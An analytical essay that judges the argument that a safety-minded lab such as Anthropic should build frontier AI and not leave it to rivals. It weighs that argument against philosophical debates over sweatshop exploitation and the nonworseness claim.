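# Is Building Frontier AI Responsibly Better Than Leaving It to Others? The Argument Judged by the Ethics of Exploitation

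## The case for building, and why exploitation bears on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build it, and some of them say openly that it could do enormous harm. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

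A company that believes frontier AI is dangerous and builds it anyway owes people an explanation. The usual one is that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, and that the world does better if some of the builders take the danger seriously. A safety-minded lab is a developer that gives this explanation.

Owners of sweatshops, factories that pay very little for hard work, can defend themselves in much the same way. They can often say truthfully that their workers would be poorer without the job. Philosophers who study exploitation have argued for decades about how much that excuses. If the defence fails because of its form, rather than because of some fact about factories, the AI labs' defence may fail for the same reason.

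### The argument in four steps

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not any particular safety-minded lab does.
2. The danger depends on how developers build it, so a careful builder lowers the risk.
3. A lab at the frontier has an influence over research, rules and rivals that it would lack outside.
4. So it is better for a safety-minded lab to build carefully than to stay out.

This wording of the argument is a reconstruction, but Anthropic has publicly asserted every part of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that the recipe for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, because the technology is so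 valuable and nobody could enforce a ban.

Amodei also suggests that AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. The argument for building doesn't need that claim, because it depends on the much narrower question of what rivals would do if one lab didn't build. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) objects that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. This objection weakens the claim about inevitability more than the claim about rivals, since one lab's absence might still change little until the regulation arrives.

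Two events in autumn 2026 nonetheless complicate the modest claim. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model (the first and longest stage of making one) until at least January, to address safety and security concerns. The delay is short, and Amodei still holds that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. But developers who say "it is coming anyway" are partly predicting their own actions, and the delay shows that they have some choice about those.

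On the second step, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on what developers do, rather than being fixed like those of a dice roll. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

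All of that seems right, but it concerns only the careful lab's own models. If a careful lab enters and every other lab goes on as before, the world contains all the dangerous models it would have contained anyway, plus some safer ones, and the total risk rises a little. For the total to fall, the careful lab has to replace a worse one, change how the others behave, or supply something that protects people from the others' models. Amodei claims the last two. He expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against badly built AI, and he expects Anthropic's practices to spread. The case for building therefore depends mostly on influence.

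The second step also depends on a condition that Anthropic itself stated. Careful building lowers the risk only if the safety problem is hard but solvable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes scenarios ranging from one in which existing safety techniques are nearly good enough to one in which nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. In that worst case, the company wrote, developers must not build very advanced AI at all, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. It added that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

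### What a place at the frontier is supposed to buy

The same document makes the fullest case for influence over research. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model against a written set of principles. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of the danger. It acknowledged that research done for safety may speed up the arrival of the technology it is meant to make safe.

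In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures. He now wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to be able to block their release. This is the company's own account of its influence, and it doesn't show what legislators would have done without Anthropic. But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile critique by a pseudonymous author, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Amodei calls influence on rivals the "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practice because talented staff and customers reward it.

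Together, these claims are meant to show that the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei says so in almost those words. But Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports that Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, left in part because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. Both sides are relying on judgement, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic for comparison.

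It is less clear that other labs would defend themselves in the same way. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. They were agreeing about how fast the industry should go, and a company could want a slower race, or better rules for it, without believing that its own presence makes the race safer. This report judges Anthropic's version of the argument.

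### Carlsmith's concession

Anthropic's leaders usually also justify building AI by the good it could do. In his September essay, Amodei writes of curing most major diseases within five to ten years. If benefits that large alone justified the risk, a lab could defend itself without mentioning its rivals.

Joe Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, do not currently justify the risk of building it. Carlsmith spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risk of AI catastrophe, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the post announcing the move, he put the probability that this technology destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits and wrote that no developer, Anthropic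 included, has an adequate plan. He thinks "the only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence rest on the prospect that another developer will go ahead if one holds back.

Carlsmith thinks this probably holds even for a selfish person who cares only about the near term, since that person would also be better off waiting a few years for the science of safety to improve. So the whole case rests on the first step of the argument, because in his view nothing would justify the attempt if there were no rivals. Amodei would not accept this, since he believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But Carlsmith made the concession when he was joining Anthropic and had good reason to want a broader defence.

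Carlsmith does not conclude that Anthropic should close. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to do what Anthropic is doing, but it does not follow that one company should quit in the world as it is. He considers the reply that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma (each does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if all had held back), so a decent lab should act as it wants every lab to act. He answers that some of the other labs have made clear they would keep going whatever anyone else did, so setting an example would not change what they do.

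He is also wary of his own premise. He notes that it is easy to give bad justifications of this kind, such as reasoning that others will build frontier AI regardless when one would like "to be part of the action". He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, but he warns that this exercise can mislead, because one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

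### Exploitation and the sweatshop

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) distinguishes two kinds. Harmful exploitation, such as sex trafficking, leaves the victim worse off than before. Mutually beneficial exploitation leaves both parties better off, and it interests philosophers more because it is harder to say what is wrong with it.

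The sweatshop is the standard case of exploitation, and the encyclopedia illustrates it with numbers. An hour of a worker's labour is worth $10 to the employer, and bare subsistence costs the worker $2. The employer could pay $9 and still make a profit, but pays $3 because the worker has nowhere else to go. Together they gain $8, of which the employer gets $7 and the worker gets $1.

Whether the worker is better or worse off depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares the deal. She is a dollar better off than she would be with no job, but three dollars worse off than she would be with an even split, which would have paid her $6. An even split may not be the right test of fairness, and according to the encyclopedia, unequal division cannot explain every case of exploitation. But on most accounts there is some fair deal that she did not get, and the dollar she gained does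 not make up for that.

The factory owner's defence considers only whether the worker gained. She took the job, and without the factory she would have had less. Some philosophers generalize this into the nonworseness claim, that such a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if the owner was free not to offer one.

A safety-minded lab reasons in much the same way. The owner asks critics to picture the town without the factory, and Amodei asks them to picture the industry without Anthropic. Both are doing something that looks wrong, and both answer that the people it affects would be worse off without it. Both also stand to gain. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a $30 trillion potential market. The answer can still be true, as it is for the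 sweatshop worker, who does have her extra dollar.

The most important difference between the two cases is consent. The worker accepts an offer, perhaps under pressure, but she could refuse it. AI developers expose everyone to the risk without asking. Carlsmith, despite his hopes for Anthropic, objects to any private company having the power to put all of humanity in such danger. So it would be too quick to say that the labs exploit the public in the way that the factory exploits its workers. The labs and the factory owner share a form of excuse, but the labs have to defend theirs without the consent that considerably strengthens the owner's.

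Philosophers of exploitation have written about wages, drug trials and the price of water in a desert, but none seems to have applied this work to AI developers at any length. The applications to AI developers here are therefore inferences, except where a named author makes them.

### Three options

The factory owner could open no factory, open one and pay $3, or open one and pay a fair wage. An AI developer also has three choices.

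- **Staying out** means not developing frontier AI at all. It need not mean doing nothing. Carlsmith imagines Anthropic one day leaving the race to work on advocacy and published safety research.
- **Careful entry** means building frontier AI with the precautions that the developer could afford.
- **Careless entry** means building it without them.

Amodei described nearly the same options in September 2026. In his account, not building AI gives up its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers, building it too fast is reckless, and Anthropic has looked for a middle way. Whether it has found one is disputed. CA23 argues from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing towards the strongest AI it believes it can keep under control, and intends to pause only then. Amodei denies that the strategy is a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

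Anthropic's safety framework is its published policy on which safeguards its models need at each level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, in early versions of the framework, the company committed itself to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations if others do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

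That may be true, but the first step of the argument is being used here for a second purpose. It began as a reason to enter the field, and now it is a reason to promise less after entering. The first use compares careful entry with staying out, while the second compares more care with less. A lab that answers a complaint about its precautions by describing the world without it has defended its decision to enter, when the critic asked whether it should take more care.

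## The claim that a beneficial deal cannot be worse than no deal

The nonworseness claim does not cover every deal that leaves both sides better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the deal must meet four conditions:

- Both parties end up better off than they would with no deal.
- Both agree to it.
- Nobody outside the deal loses by it.
- The party accused of exploitation had a right not to deal at all.

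If all four hold, making the deal cannot be morally worse than not making it, however lopsided the terms. The right not to deal matters as much as the benefit. A lifeguard who demands $500 before pulling a swimmer out of the water leaves the swimmer better off than if the swimmer had drowned. But the lifeguard had a duty to attempt the rescue with or without payment, so that comparison doesn't excuse the demand.

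The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the claim and discussed it in *Exploitation* (1996). He rejected it, as Richard notes in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (2021), and most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of it too. They still debate it because it is hard to say where the argument for it goes wrong.

### How the argument runs

Take again the employer who pays $3 an hour and gains $7, while the worker gains $1. With no deal, neither gains anything.

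1. The employer would do nothing wrong by hiring nobody.
2. Compared with hiring nobody, hiring at $3 makes both people better off, with the worker's agreement, and makes no one else worse off.
3. One act can be morally worse than another only if it is worse for somebody.
4. So hiring at $3 is not morally worse than hiring nobody.

Anyone who rejects this claim has to say who has a complaint. The worker can object that she got $3 when she could have had $6, but that compares two ways of hiring her, and she would have had neither amount if the employer had stayed away. Defenders of the claim add that a critic who ranks the unfair deal below no deal would apparently rather both people got nothing than shared a gain unequally. According to Richard, they consider a theory of fairness with that result perverse.

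Philosophers draw conclusions of different strengths from this. The weakest is that the deal is no worse than no deal. Richard states a stronger version, that the deal cannot count as wrongful exploitation. This requires the further premise that whatever is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, describes a still stronger version, that others should permit the deal. That doesn't follow automatically, because people can act wrongly without giving anyone else the right to stop them. The philosopher David Faraci defends a view of this kind about sweatshops. On his view, the employer may well be exploiting the workers, but outsiders should not interfere because the workers gain from the arrangement.

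### Zwolinski on sweatshops and price gouging

Matt Zwolinski, one of the claim's most influential defenders, relies on a nearly unqualified version of it. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates 2022) illustrates the puzzle that motivates him with two hypothetical electronics firms. Apple makes its products in Chinese sweatshops and pays no more than the market requires. Mapple makes its products in automated factories in California. The public condemns Apple and praises Mapple, although only Apple does anything for poor workers in China.

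In *Which is Worse*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Zwolinski compares sweatshop owners with his readers. He argues that sweatshops usually make poor people better off, or the workers wouldn't take the jobs. Most of us do nothing that seriously improves the lives of people in desperate poverty, apart from giving a few dollars to the Red Cross after a tsunami, so he finds it odd to think of the factory owner as much worse than us. The same reasoning applies to a trader who drives into a disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices, since the people who stayed at home helped no one and nobody blames them.

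In a note to the post, Zwolinski limits his argument to firms that profit from a hardship somebody else caused. If a company colludes with a government to push farmers off their land and then offers them factory work, the farmers may prefer the job to every option they have left and still be worse off than if the company had never come. The argument therefore requires a no-deal baseline that the firm did not itself make worse.

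He also admits that the puzzle has two possible solutions. One is that exploitation is less bad than we thought, and the other is that neglect is worse. The nonworseness claim concerns only how the two compare, so it is compatible with both being terrible. But someone who concludes that neglect is seriously wrong has given up one of the claim's conditions, since the firm then had no right to stay away. (Joe Horton argues this about Western companies, on the ground that they could help at no cost to themselves.)

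Wertheimer's main counterexample was a marriage. A would do nothing wrong by not marrying B, but A proposes on unfair terms for money, housework and childcare. B would rather accept than stay single. Wertheimer thought it was not preposterous to say that A acts worse by marrying B on these terms than by not marrying B at all. Richard explains this judgement by a change of baseline. Once two people are married, we measure how one treats the other against a fair marriage, and it no longer matters that B might otherwise have been single.

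Zwolinski shares the intuition behind the example but distrusts it. He reasonably worries that the description may skew our reaction, because it dwells on the bad marriage and omits whatever makes B's single life worse. He also suspects that marriage is a special case, and that our reaction to it wouldn't carry over to business between strangers. He accepts the claim despite its odd results, because he finds it just as odd that helping a little could be worse than not helping. But if marriage is special, then a relationship that nobody had to enter can create duties of fairness once people are in it. The remaining question is whether employment is that kind of relationship.

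### Kates's jointly baked cake

Michael Kates argues against the claim without relying on intimacy. He grants all its conditions for the sake of argument and compares two ways of making a cake. In the first, A bakes it alone and offers B a slice. B can hope for a bigger slice but has no right to one, because the cake belongs to A. In the second, A has the oven and the ingredients but cannot bake, so B bakes it. A was free to choose a different baker, but A may not decide alone how much B gets, because the cake belongs to both of them.

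Kates observes that defenders of sweatshops nearly always talk as if the first case were the right model. Zwolinski and Benjamin Powell write of firms that help and benefit people, and they ask why giving some help should oblige anyone to give more. Kates replies that a wage isn't a gift, because the worker helped to produce the money it comes from. Both the owner's factory and the worker's labour were needed to produce that money, so being necessary gives neither of them the right to set the terms.

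Kates next draws on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. In Broome's sense, you have a claim to something when there is a reason why you in particular should get it, so that you are wronged if you don't. Fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Kates takes no position on how strong the worker's claim is compared with the owner's, so his theory doesn't specify a particular wage. If the two claims were equal, the $8 surplus in the example would be split evenly and the wage would be $6.

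The owner's duty to pay a fair wage is a conditional obligation, meaning it applies only if the owner does something optional. Wertheimer thought that anyone who rejects the nonworseness claim must believe in such duties, and must also believe that the owner owes the extra money to the workers even when poorer people outside the factory would benefit more. Kates accepts both. The people outside may have other kinds of claims, but they did not help make the product.

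Kates's theory doesn't condemn everything that people call exploitation. Someone who buys a generator after a hurricane didn't help make it, so Kates sees no reason to say that the seller exploits the buyer, though the price may be objectionable for other reasons. He and Zwolinski are therefore closer on price gouging than their general positions suggest.

Powell and Zwolinski have a good reply to the argument about wages. Even if the worker has a right to $6, she can give it up, and she may prefer $3 to nothing if the owner will hire her only on that condition. Kates answers that this reply concedes the point in dispute, that the owner had an obligation. He also argues that the worker ought not to give up her right, because accepting less weakens the bargaining power of other workers who are holding out for a fair wage, at least where there are many more workers than jobs.

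That may well be true of real sweatshops, but Kates had promised to show that the claim fails even when no outsider loses anything, and here outsiders lose. He still needs a reason why a worker cannot waive her share when nobody else would suffer. He says elsewhere in the article that sweatshop workers can't hold out for more because they would starve, and one could try to build a reason from that. But he also says that their consent is valid, so the reason would need further argument.

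Kates also allows that other considerations can outweigh the duty to pay fairly. He discusses a case from Brian Berkey in which an employer can hire either a desperate person at an unfair wage or a comfortable person at a fair one. Berkey thinks hiring the desperate person might be better overall, and Kates says this is consistent with his theory. Kates therefore has a strong case that the underpaid worker is wronged, but he has not shown that her employer acts worse than one who never hired her.

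### Injustice in the background, and harm to outsiders

Michael Barnes objects to using the nonworseness claim to recommend sweatshops as a path to development. The newspaper columnist Nicholas Kristof made that recommendation bluntly in 2009, when he wrote that the trouble in the poorest countries is that sweatshops don't exploit enough people.

Barnes first tries to show that sweatshop pay is unfair even by a narrow standard. Some philosophers count a deal as exploitative whenever one party gains from an injustice in the other's background (macro-fairness). Barnes thinks this standard is too broad, because it would cover almost any business in a poor country, and also a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. He prefers to look only at the terms of the deal itself (micro-fairness). Wertheimer's test, the best known of this kind, defines a fair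 price as roughly what informed and unpressured people would agree on in a competitive market. If a tow-truck driver who normally charges $10 demands $200 from a motorist stranded in the snow, the price is unfair by this test, because competition from a second driver would have forced it down.

Barnes argues that sweatshop wages probably fail the test too, since desperate workers face few employers. This part of his case is rather weak, because he doesn't estimate the competitive wage and concedes that Wertheimer never made clear which features of real markets the test removes. Kates expects that workers would get very little under the test even if the market were perfectly competitive, because so many people would still be looking for so few jobs.

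Barnes's more important objection is about the baseline. The nonworseness claim compares the worker's situation under the deal with her situation before the offer, without questioning that earlier situation. Barnes argues that much of the poverty that makes a bad job attractive comes from injustice, and that rich countries and their companies have helped shape the global economy that keeps people poor. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, he holds that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they are not to blame for it. A snowstorm that makes shovels scarce creates no such responsibility, which is one reason he objects less to price gouging than to sweatshops.

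This shows that the claim is incomplete, but not that it is false. The firm that stays in California may also profit from the unjust structure. If it does, it has the same responsibility and has done even less about it. To show that the sweatshop is morally worse than the absent firm, Barnes would have to show that opening the factory involves a company more deeply in the injustice. Otherwise his reasoning points towards Zwolinski's other solution, that staying away is less innocent than it looked. Barnes thinks there is some truth in the claim. He does not want governments simply to close sweatshops, and he would tolerate some exploitation where better terms are not available soon.

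The same puzzle comes up in medical research. Erik Malmqvist's *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* (2017) concerns clinical trials that sponsors move to developing countries. The prevailing ethical rules do not require a sponsor to run a trial in a poor country, even if people there would benefit considerably from taking part. But a sponsor that does run one there must not exploit the participants, even if they would gain from it and agree to it.

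Kates counts Malmqvist among the critics who answer that real deals of this kind often harm people outside them. This answer does not dispute the claim, only whether it applies to such deals. It needs evidence in each case that the deal harms someone outside it. Kates's point about bargaining power suggests one way this could happen. If one group of participants accepts a trial that offers them little, the next group may find it harder to ask for more. If nobody outside the deal loses anything, or the loss is trivial, a critic who relies on this answer has no remaining objection to the deal.

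### Whether the jobs do any good

All these arguments start from the premise that the worker gains. Zwolinski thinks we can know this almost without checking, since people who did not expect to gain would not take the job. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that being exploited by capitalists is a much smaller misery than not being exploited at all. But whether a job leaves someone better off is an empirical question, and economists have tested it.

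*Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (Blattman and Dercon, 2016) describes an experiment with five firms in Ethiopia: two commercial farms that grew vegetables and flowers, and three factories that made bottled water, shoes and clothing. The firms screened applicants in their usual way for low-skilled, entry-level jobs. A lottery then sorted nearly 1,000 of these applicants into three groups: 304 received job offers, 285 received five days of business training and a grant of about $300, and 358, the control group, received neither. Four in five applicants were women, and the average age was 22. The jobs took 45 to 50 hours a week and typically paid $1 to $1.50 a day.

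Almost a third of the people offered jobs quit within a month, and 77% quit within a year. After a year, the groups compared as follows.

| | Control group | Job offer | Grant and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a factory or commercial farm | 20% | 32% | 9% |
| Earnings | About $3 a week | No detectable gain | About a third higher |
| Great difficulty with simple daily activities | 4% | 7.3% | No significant rise |

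So the average applicant who got an offer was no richer than one who did not, and was more likely to have a serious health problem. An offer left applicants no richer because the control group went from working about seven and a half hours a week before the study to about 26 a year later, much of it in informal jobs that tended to pay more per hour than the factories. Comparing the factory job with the unemployment most applicants were in when they applied would have overestimated its benefit, because many of them would not have stayed unemployed.

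The health result deserves some caution because participants reported their own health and knew which group they were in. The effect also seems to have been temporary. *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) reports a five-year follow-up that reached about 84% of the sample and found no remaining effect of the job offer on health, income or employment. The gains from the grant had also disappeared. Only about one in six people still worked in a factory, even among those who had won the offer.

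A second experiment in Ethiopia found better early results for factory jobs. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), in *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?*, followed 687 young women seeking work in a new industrial park, some of whom got help with their applications. Eight months later, the women who had help were more likely to have a job and had higher earnings and savings. After four years, the effects on employment and income had largely disappeared.

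None of this proves that the workers chose badly. Many told Blattman and Dercon's team that they used factory work as a stopgap when something had gone wrong, and a few weeks' wages can be worth having even if they have no detectable effect a year later. There was also weak evidence that the applicants with the poorest prospects gained income. The workplaces were decent by the standards of the sweatshop debate, and the researchers call them professional and well maintained and saw no coercion. But most applicants had only a vague idea of what the work involved, and many learned the wage only when the firm hired them. Although their acceptance shows that they hoped to gain, finding out whether they did required following the applicants who were turned away.

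### The claim applied to AI

Suppose a safety-minded lab meets every condition. It was free to stay out of frontier AI. Everyone its models affect is better off than if it had stayed out and has agreed to what it is doing, and nobody else loses. Building would then be morally no worse than staying out, so someone who finds no fault with a software company that never trained a frontier model could not judge the lab morally worse than that company.

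The lab would still have to answer to governments. Zwolinski opposes regulating sweatshops because he expects firms to respond by cutting jobs, which would hurt the workers. A similar argument for leaving AI labs alone would need evidence that regulation would make people less safe, and the nonworseness claim doesn't provide it.

Very large benefits could also be a problem for the lab. A developer that could sharply reduce the risk of a global catastrophe without sacrificing much might have no right to stay out, just as the lifeguard has no right to stay on the beach. The nonworseness claim would then not apply, and the lab could not defend its conduct by pointing out that it could have done nothing.

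But if staying out is optional, the claim can also be used to defend careless labs. Imagine that the chance of an AI disaster is 10% if the lab stays out, 9% if it enters carelessly and 6% if it enters with every precaution it can afford. These numbers are invented, but they have the same structure as the wages. Like the $3 wage, careless entry is better for everyone than nothing but much worse than what the lab could have offered. As long as the other conditions hold, the claim implies that careless entry is no worse than staying out. If whatever is no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible, the lab may leave out the precautions that would have reduced the risk to 6%.

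## How careless building could be wrong yet no worse than staying out

Critics can resist this defence of careless entry in two ways. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, thinks that many philosophers would answer the parallel argument for sweatshops by denying that a deal is morally better just because the worker gains. Critics can instead grant that the deal is no worse than no deal, but deny that this makes it permissible. They could then accept everything a lab claims about the good it does and still hold that the lab acts wrongly.

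### Bob and the two children

Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, asks whether people who think exploitation is wrong must also think we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. Muñoz (2021), in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, retells Horton's example. Bob, a stranger, needs $1,000 for a medical procedure to save his eyesight. You have the money and did nothing to cause his problem. You offer it in return for 100 days in your sweatshop, working 16 hours a day with no breaks or days off, which comes to about 63 cents an hour. Bob would eagerly accept, because he would rather do the work than lose his sight.

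Four claims about this case all look plausible:

1. It is wrong to give Bob the $1,000 in exchange for sweatshop labour.
2. It is permissible to keep the $1,000.
3. If one option is wrong and another is permissible, you ought to choose the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. It is not the case that you ought to keep the money rather than offer Bob the sweatshop deal.

These claims cannot all be true. If the deal is wrong and keeping the money is permissible, the general principle in the third claim, which Muñoz calls Worse to Do Wrong, implies that you ought to keep the money rather than offer the deal. According to the fourth claim, this is false, because keeping the money leaves Bob to a fate he considers worse.

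Horton had already found the same pattern in a case that involves no exploitation. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one of them by holding open a small escape route, which will crush both your arms. You could just as easily save both by holding open a bigger one, which would also crush both your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, since the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one child, since you could save the other with no further sacrifice. Together with Worse to Do Wrong, these judgements imply that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) explains why Horton finds this unacceptable. Someone who dislikes one of the children might be willing to save only the other, and a good moral view would surely not discourage that rescue.

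### Horton's break-even deal

Horton solves Bob's case by denying that you may keep the money. Bob's 100 days of labour are worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him the $1,000 for less work in decent conditions and still break even. Compared with keeping the money, this deal would save his sight and cost you nothing.

The principle behind this is Costless Rescue. Under it, you act wrongly if you fail to protect someone from serious harm when you could do so without loss to anyone and without breaking a moral constraint. A moral constraint is a rule that holds even when breaking it would do more good, such as the rule against killing one person to save five.

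Keeping the money and offering the sweatshop deal are therefore both wrong, but if those were your only two choices, you should offer the deal. That removes the contradiction, but Horton must then also condemn firms that stay out of poor countries where they could break even.

Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not exist. Suppose contract law or the market leaves you with only three options: keep the money, exploit Bob or give him the money outright. Giving it away costs $1,000, so Costless Rescue does not require it. Keeping the money is permissible again, and the puzzle returns.

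Muñoz thinks many real exploiters are in this position, and gives the example of Hong Kong's treatment of foreign domestic workers. Many work 15 hours a day, six days a week, with no hope of permanent residence, and must leave if they quit a job and cannot find another within two weeks. Muñoz considers this clearly exploitative, though no worse than closing the border. But he doubts that the government could work out which policy would let it break even, because it would have to weigh economic growth against benefits to immigrants.

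Horton could reply that exploiting Bob is wrong only when a break-even deal is available. Muñoz thinks this is probably Horton's best reply, but answers that even then you would be using Bob's desperation to enrich yourself. It would indeed be odd if a law that happened to ban break-even deals made the sweatshop deal permissible.

Horton solves the case of the two children differently. In his view, someone willing to give up both arms to save one child must save both children, while someone unwilling to do so may save neither. Pummer objects that morality would then require less of ungenerous people than of generous ones. Horton accepts that his two puzzles need separate solutions, whereas Muñoz thinks one solution works for both.

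### Muñoz's right not to deal

Muñoz rejects Worse to Do Wrong, which Horton had defended with everyday examples. In one, you may compliment someone or keep quiet, but you may not insult them, so you ought to keep quiet rather than insult them. Muñoz agrees about that case but points out that a false principle can still be right some of the time. He thinks this one appeals to us because we picture our options on a single scale from worst to best, where everything above some point is permissible and everything below it is wrong. On that picture, any permissible option must rank above any wrong one.

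He argues that whether an option is permissible depends on both moral reasons and prerogatives, which a single scale cannot represent. Moral reasons make an option better. A prerogative is a moral permission not to make a personal sacrifice, and it justifies an option without making it better. An option is required only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative.

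In the collapsing building, you have the most reason to save both children and the least to save neither, but you may save neither because you have a prerogative to keep your arms. That prerogative does not let you save one child rather than two, since you would lose both arms either way. As Muñoz puts it, a right not to sacrifice does not include a right to waste your sacrifice. Saving only one child is therefore wrong, although it is no worse than saving neither.

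He treats Bob's case the same way. Your right not to deal with Bob does not give you a right to exploit him.

However, treating Bob better means losing the fruits of his labour. If losing your arms gives you a prerogative, why doesn't losing 1,600 hours of cheap work? Muñoz raises this question himself and replies that exploitation must involve a deeper wrong than a failure to be generous, but he does not identify it. In a note, he suggests the answer may lie in the widely held view among philosophers that nobody has a prerogative to get rich by violating a constraint, such as a right against harm. If exploitation violates a constraint even when the victim gains and consents, the exploiter has no such prerogative.

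So Muñoz shows that three common judgements about Bob are consistent, but he doesn't show that exploiting Bob is wrong. The judgements are that you may keep the money, that you may not exploit Bob, and that exploiting him is no worse than keeping the money.

### Whether a wrong act can beat a permissible one

Some philosophers keep the principle that Muñoz rejects. In *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, Tucker argues that permissible acts are always better than wrong alternatives, because otherwise morality's verdicts would sometimes conflict with its rankings.

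Anyone who agrees must accept that adding a third option can change how the other two compare. In an example from Parfit (1996), a woman could have a child with a disability. If she could also have the same child without the disability, choosing the disability for him would be wrong. Since acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly, that choice could now rank below a permissible option that it did not rank below before.

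Ferguson's own solution is to keep the principle that permissible acts are better than wrong ones and weaken the nonworseness claim. His replacement, Weak Non-worseness, holds only that if some consensual deals would benefit both sides, at least one of those deals is morally better than no deal. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $1 for an apple, a buyer would pay nearly $2.50, and the fair price is $1.50. A sale at $1.50 is then better than no sale, but a sale at $2 can be worse than no sale, even though both people would gain, because the seller could have charged the fair price.

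That is easy enough to accept about apples, but in Bob's case it means that if you could have offered him a fair deal, letting him go blind would be better than offering him the sweatshop deal. Horton and Muñoz both avoid that result.

Kates counts Bailey among the critics who offer counterexamples to the nonworseness claim. Bailey's 2011 article is about "better-than-permissible acts". Ferguson holds that such an act must itself be permissible, because a wrong act can never rank above a permissible one, while Muñoz holds that it need not be.

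Faraci (2025), in *Better but Wrong*, has a good test case for this. Two swimmers are drowning, and a robotic boat on the shore has two buttons. If you get in and press "Both", the boat will rescue both swimmers, and if you press "One", it will rescue only one. The chance that the boat will capsize and everyone will drown is the same either way. Staying ashore seems permissible and pressing "One" seems wrong, yet pressing "One" also seems better than staying ashore. The act itself seems better, and not only its outcome, because if the boat had no "Both" button, pressing "One" would surely be the better thing to do.

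Faraci shows that a model like Muñoz's fits these judgements, but he doesn't conclude that it is right. The main reason to accept the model is the belief that doing less than the best is sometimes permissible. He suspects people may hold this belief partly because it is more pleasant to think they are acting rightly than to admit to doing wrong for understandable reasons.

### Faraci's Reasonable View

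In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) describes a deal that meets every condition of the nonworseness claim. An owner offers a man full-time work at a wage too low to meet his basic needs, though she could pay more and still make a profit. Faraci's Reasonable View is that she acts wrongly, but outsiders should do nothing that would lead her to withdraw the offer.

Three rules together produce this result:

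- Promoting people's welfare is good but optional, so the owner need not hire anyone.
- Dividing gains unfairly is wrong unless a fair division is impossible or would itself be wrong. If the owner hires the man, she must therefore pay him fairly.
- Forcing people to do what they may permissibly decline to do is wrong, so outsiders may not force her to hire him at a fair wage.

Only the owner can choose a fair deal. Faraci assumes that anything outsiders might do would end her offer, so they have to choose between an unfair gain for the worker and no gain at all.

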